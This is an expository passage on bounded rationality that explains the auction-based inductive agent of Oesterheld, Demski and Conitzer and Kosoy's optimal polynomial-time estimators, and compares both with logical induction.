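An agent that only has to make decisions can run almost as fast as the strategies it learns from. Oesterheld, Demski and Conitzer (2023) study such an agent in *A Theory of Bounded Inductive Rationality*. In each round, the agent chooses from a finite set of options, estimates the reward for that choice, and then receives a reward between 0 and 1.

The agent learns from a list of *hypotheses*. In each round, a hypothesis consists of a recommended option and a promised reward for taking it. The list might contain every hypothesis that some program can compute in round t using a number of steps proportional to t². The agent *tests* a hypothesis by taking the recommended option, and *rejects* it in any round when the promised reward exceeds the agent's own estimate.

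Oesterheld and colleagues call an agent a boundedly rational inductive agent if it meets two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** The average of the agent's estimates minus its rewards must eventually stay below any positive number, however small.
- **Coverage.** If the agent rejects a hypothesis infinitely often, the hypothesis must have a bad record. The record is the sum, over the rounds in which the agent tested it, of the reward minus the promise. In the rounds in which the agent rejects the hypothesis, this sum must tend to minus infinity.

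Both conditions are necessary. An agent that always estimates 0 never overestimates, however badly it chooses, and an agent that always estimates 1 never rejects a hypothesis. Together, the conditions ensure that the agent gets as much reward as its reliable hypotheses predict.

Their main example is a bet on the digits of π. In round t, the agent chooses between a sure payment and a bet that pays the 2ᵗ-th binary digit of π, which is 0 or 1. Suppose the sure payment alternates between 0.3 and 0.6, and the agent cannot predict the digits. A hypothesis that always recommends the sure payment and promises exactly that amount never breaks its promise, so the agent can reject it only finitely often. From some round on, the agent's estimate must therefore be at least that round's sure payment.

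Another hypothesis recommends the digit and promises 0.49. It earns 0.5 on average when tested, so its record grows and the agent can reject it only finitely often as well. The same holds for promises of 0.499, 0.4999 and so on. In the long run, the agent's estimates must therefore average at least 0.55, the average of 0.5 and 0.6. Since the agent is not allowed to overestimate, it must also earn that much. This requires it to take the digit when the sure payment is 0.3 and the sure payment when it is 0.6, in all but a vanishing fraction of rounds.

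The theory also handles a choice that resembles the sentence χ_n. One option pays 0.5 for certain. The other pays 1 if the agent's program chooses the sure option in that round, and 0 if it doesn't. Taking the second option therefore always pays 0. An agent that knew what each option was worth and deterministically chose the better one would contradict itself, because whichever option it chose would be worth less than the other. A boundedly rational inductive agent learns to take the sure 0.5 in nearly every round.

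To show that such agents exist, Oesterheld and colleagues hold an auction in every round. Each hypothesis has some wealth and bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if its wealth is less than that reward. The agent takes the option that the highest bidder recommends and uses the bid as its estimate. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward. Suppose a hypothesis has wealth 1, wins with a bid of 0.9, and earns a reward of 0.4. Its wealth falls to 0.5, so it can no longer bid 0.9, even if it promises that much.

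Every hypothesis also receives a small allowance in each round, so even one that has lost all its wealth can eventually be tested again. Each hypothesis's allowance adds up to infinity, but the average amount handed out per round tends to zero. Since the agent's total overestimate cannot exceed the total allowance, its average overestimate cannot stay above any positive number.

The auction takes little extra computation. If each hypothesis takes time proportional to some function g(t), the agent needs time proportional to g(t) × q(t), where q can grow as slowly as one likes, as long as it is quick to compute and tends to infinity. The agent stays within this limit by running only a few hypotheses at first and rarely adding new ones. For instance, if q(t) were log₂ log₂ t, the agent could run only about four hypotheses in round one million.

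An agent needs more time than its hypotheses are allowed. If it ran within their limit, a hypothesis could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option, and promise a reward of 1. The agent would never take the recommended option, so it would never test the hypothesis, but it would reject the hypothesis whenever its own estimate was below 1. If this happened in infinitely many rounds with at least two options, it would violate coverage. The argument has the same form as the one about χ_n, but here the auction nearly reaches the lower limit.

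The auction also gives explicit bounds for finite numbers of rounds. In one allowance scheme that Oesterheld and colleagues suggest, hypothesis i receives 1/(n × i²) in each round n after round i. The agent's average overestimate is then at most about 0.012 after a thousand rounds and 0.00002 after a million. But if the tenth hypothesis never won an auction, it would need more than 10⁴⁴ rounds to accumulate a wealth of 1.

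A larger allowance of 1/(√n × i²) would cut this to about 2,800 rounds, but the bound on the average overestimate after a million rounds would rise to about 0.003. As with LIA's list of traders, the order of the hypotheses greatly affects how soon the agent learns from a particular one.

The agent is fast partly because it skips the work that makes logical induction slow. It does not assign a price to every sentence, so it doesn't have to search for prices that suit all the traders at once. It also receives its reward in every round, and the time taken to calculate that reward does not count towards its running time. In the example, somebody else has to compute the 2ᵗ-th digit of π before the next round. If the agent bet on a conjecture that nobody has settled, there would be no reward to give it.

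The criterion also does not require estimates for different claims to fit together. Oesterheld and colleagues leave open whether a modified version could guarantee this. They consider only the reward in the current round, so the agent does not learn to give up reward now to gain more later. Their guarantees about choices also hold only in the long run. They say no theory could tell people how best to spend ten hours of computing on any given problem, or what odds to accept on Goldbach's conjecture.

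### Estimates for one type of question

A polynomial-time program can also assign good probabilities if it has to answer only one type of question. Kosoy (2016), in *Optimal Polynomial-Time Estimators*, gives the example of a bet on whether the number on a passing car, 7614829, is prime. Roughly 6 per cent of numbers around that size are prime. Someone who notices that this one is not divisible by 2, 3 or 5 can raise the estimate to a little over 20 per cent without doing any more arithmetic. (The number is in fact 271 × 28,099.)

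Kosoy starts with a yes-or-no problem and, for each size k, a probability distribution over questions of that size. An estimator is a program that outputs a probability for each question. Its error is the average of (estimate − truth)², where the truth is 1 for yes and 0 for no. A polynomial-time estimator is *optimal* if no other polynomial-time estimator's error is smaller by more than an amount that quickly approaches zero as k grows.

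Under some further technical conditions, optimal estimators are calibrated. They also behave like probabilities in other ways. For example, if two answers exclude each other, the sum of their optimal estimates is an optimal estimate that one or the other is right. If some functions are easy to compute but hard to reverse, as cryptographers usually assume, then there are yes-or-no problems for which the best estimate is always 1/2. These problems correspond to unpredictable digits in logical induction.

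Sometimes no optimal estimator exists. Suppose the only question of size k is whether digit number Ack(k,k) of π is a 7. An estimate of 10 per cent has an error of 0.81 whenever the answer is yes. But for every k, either a program that always answers "yes" or one that always answers "no" has no error. An optimal estimator has to do almost as well as both programs at every large k, so it would have to predict almost perfectly whether each of these digits is a 7. If no fast program can do this, there is no optimal estimator.

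A logical inductor can assign the same claims a probability of 10 per cent if the digits are pseudorandom relative to it. The difference arises because logical induction adds up a trader's results over many days, while Kosoy compares programs separately at each size. An estimate of 10 per cent could be optimal in Kosoy's sense only if there were many questions of each size.

Kosoy proves that optimal estimators exist for every problem if programs may use *advice* and the definition of a vanishing error is suitably relaxed. Advice is a short hint that can depend on the size of the question but not on the question itself. The estimator answers quickly only because it is given the hint beforehand. Finding the hint may take an enormous amount of computation, or no program may be able to find it.

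Other problems need no such hint. If a fast program can generate random questions together with answers that are correct on average, an estimator can use them for practice. It runs every program up to a certain length on these questions for a limited time, picks the one with the smallest error, and applies it to the real question. This is still a brute-force search, but it takes polynomial time because the maximum program length grows only logarithmically.

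*Learning with Simulators* (2026) instead puts the time limit on the process that generates the data. A learner makes predictions in a sequence of rounds, and some program can generate the first t items of the data in at most p(t) steps. The learner tries to do nearly as well as the best rule in a given class. For classes with bounded VC dimension, a standard measure of complexity, an algorithm achieves the best possible guarantee. The algorithm runs in time polynomial in the number of rounds and in the time needed to generate the data, if it can call a separate procedure that finds a rule to fit past examples.

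These guarantees hold after any finite number of rounds. They depend on an assumption that is not part of logical induction, since its deductive process has no time limit.
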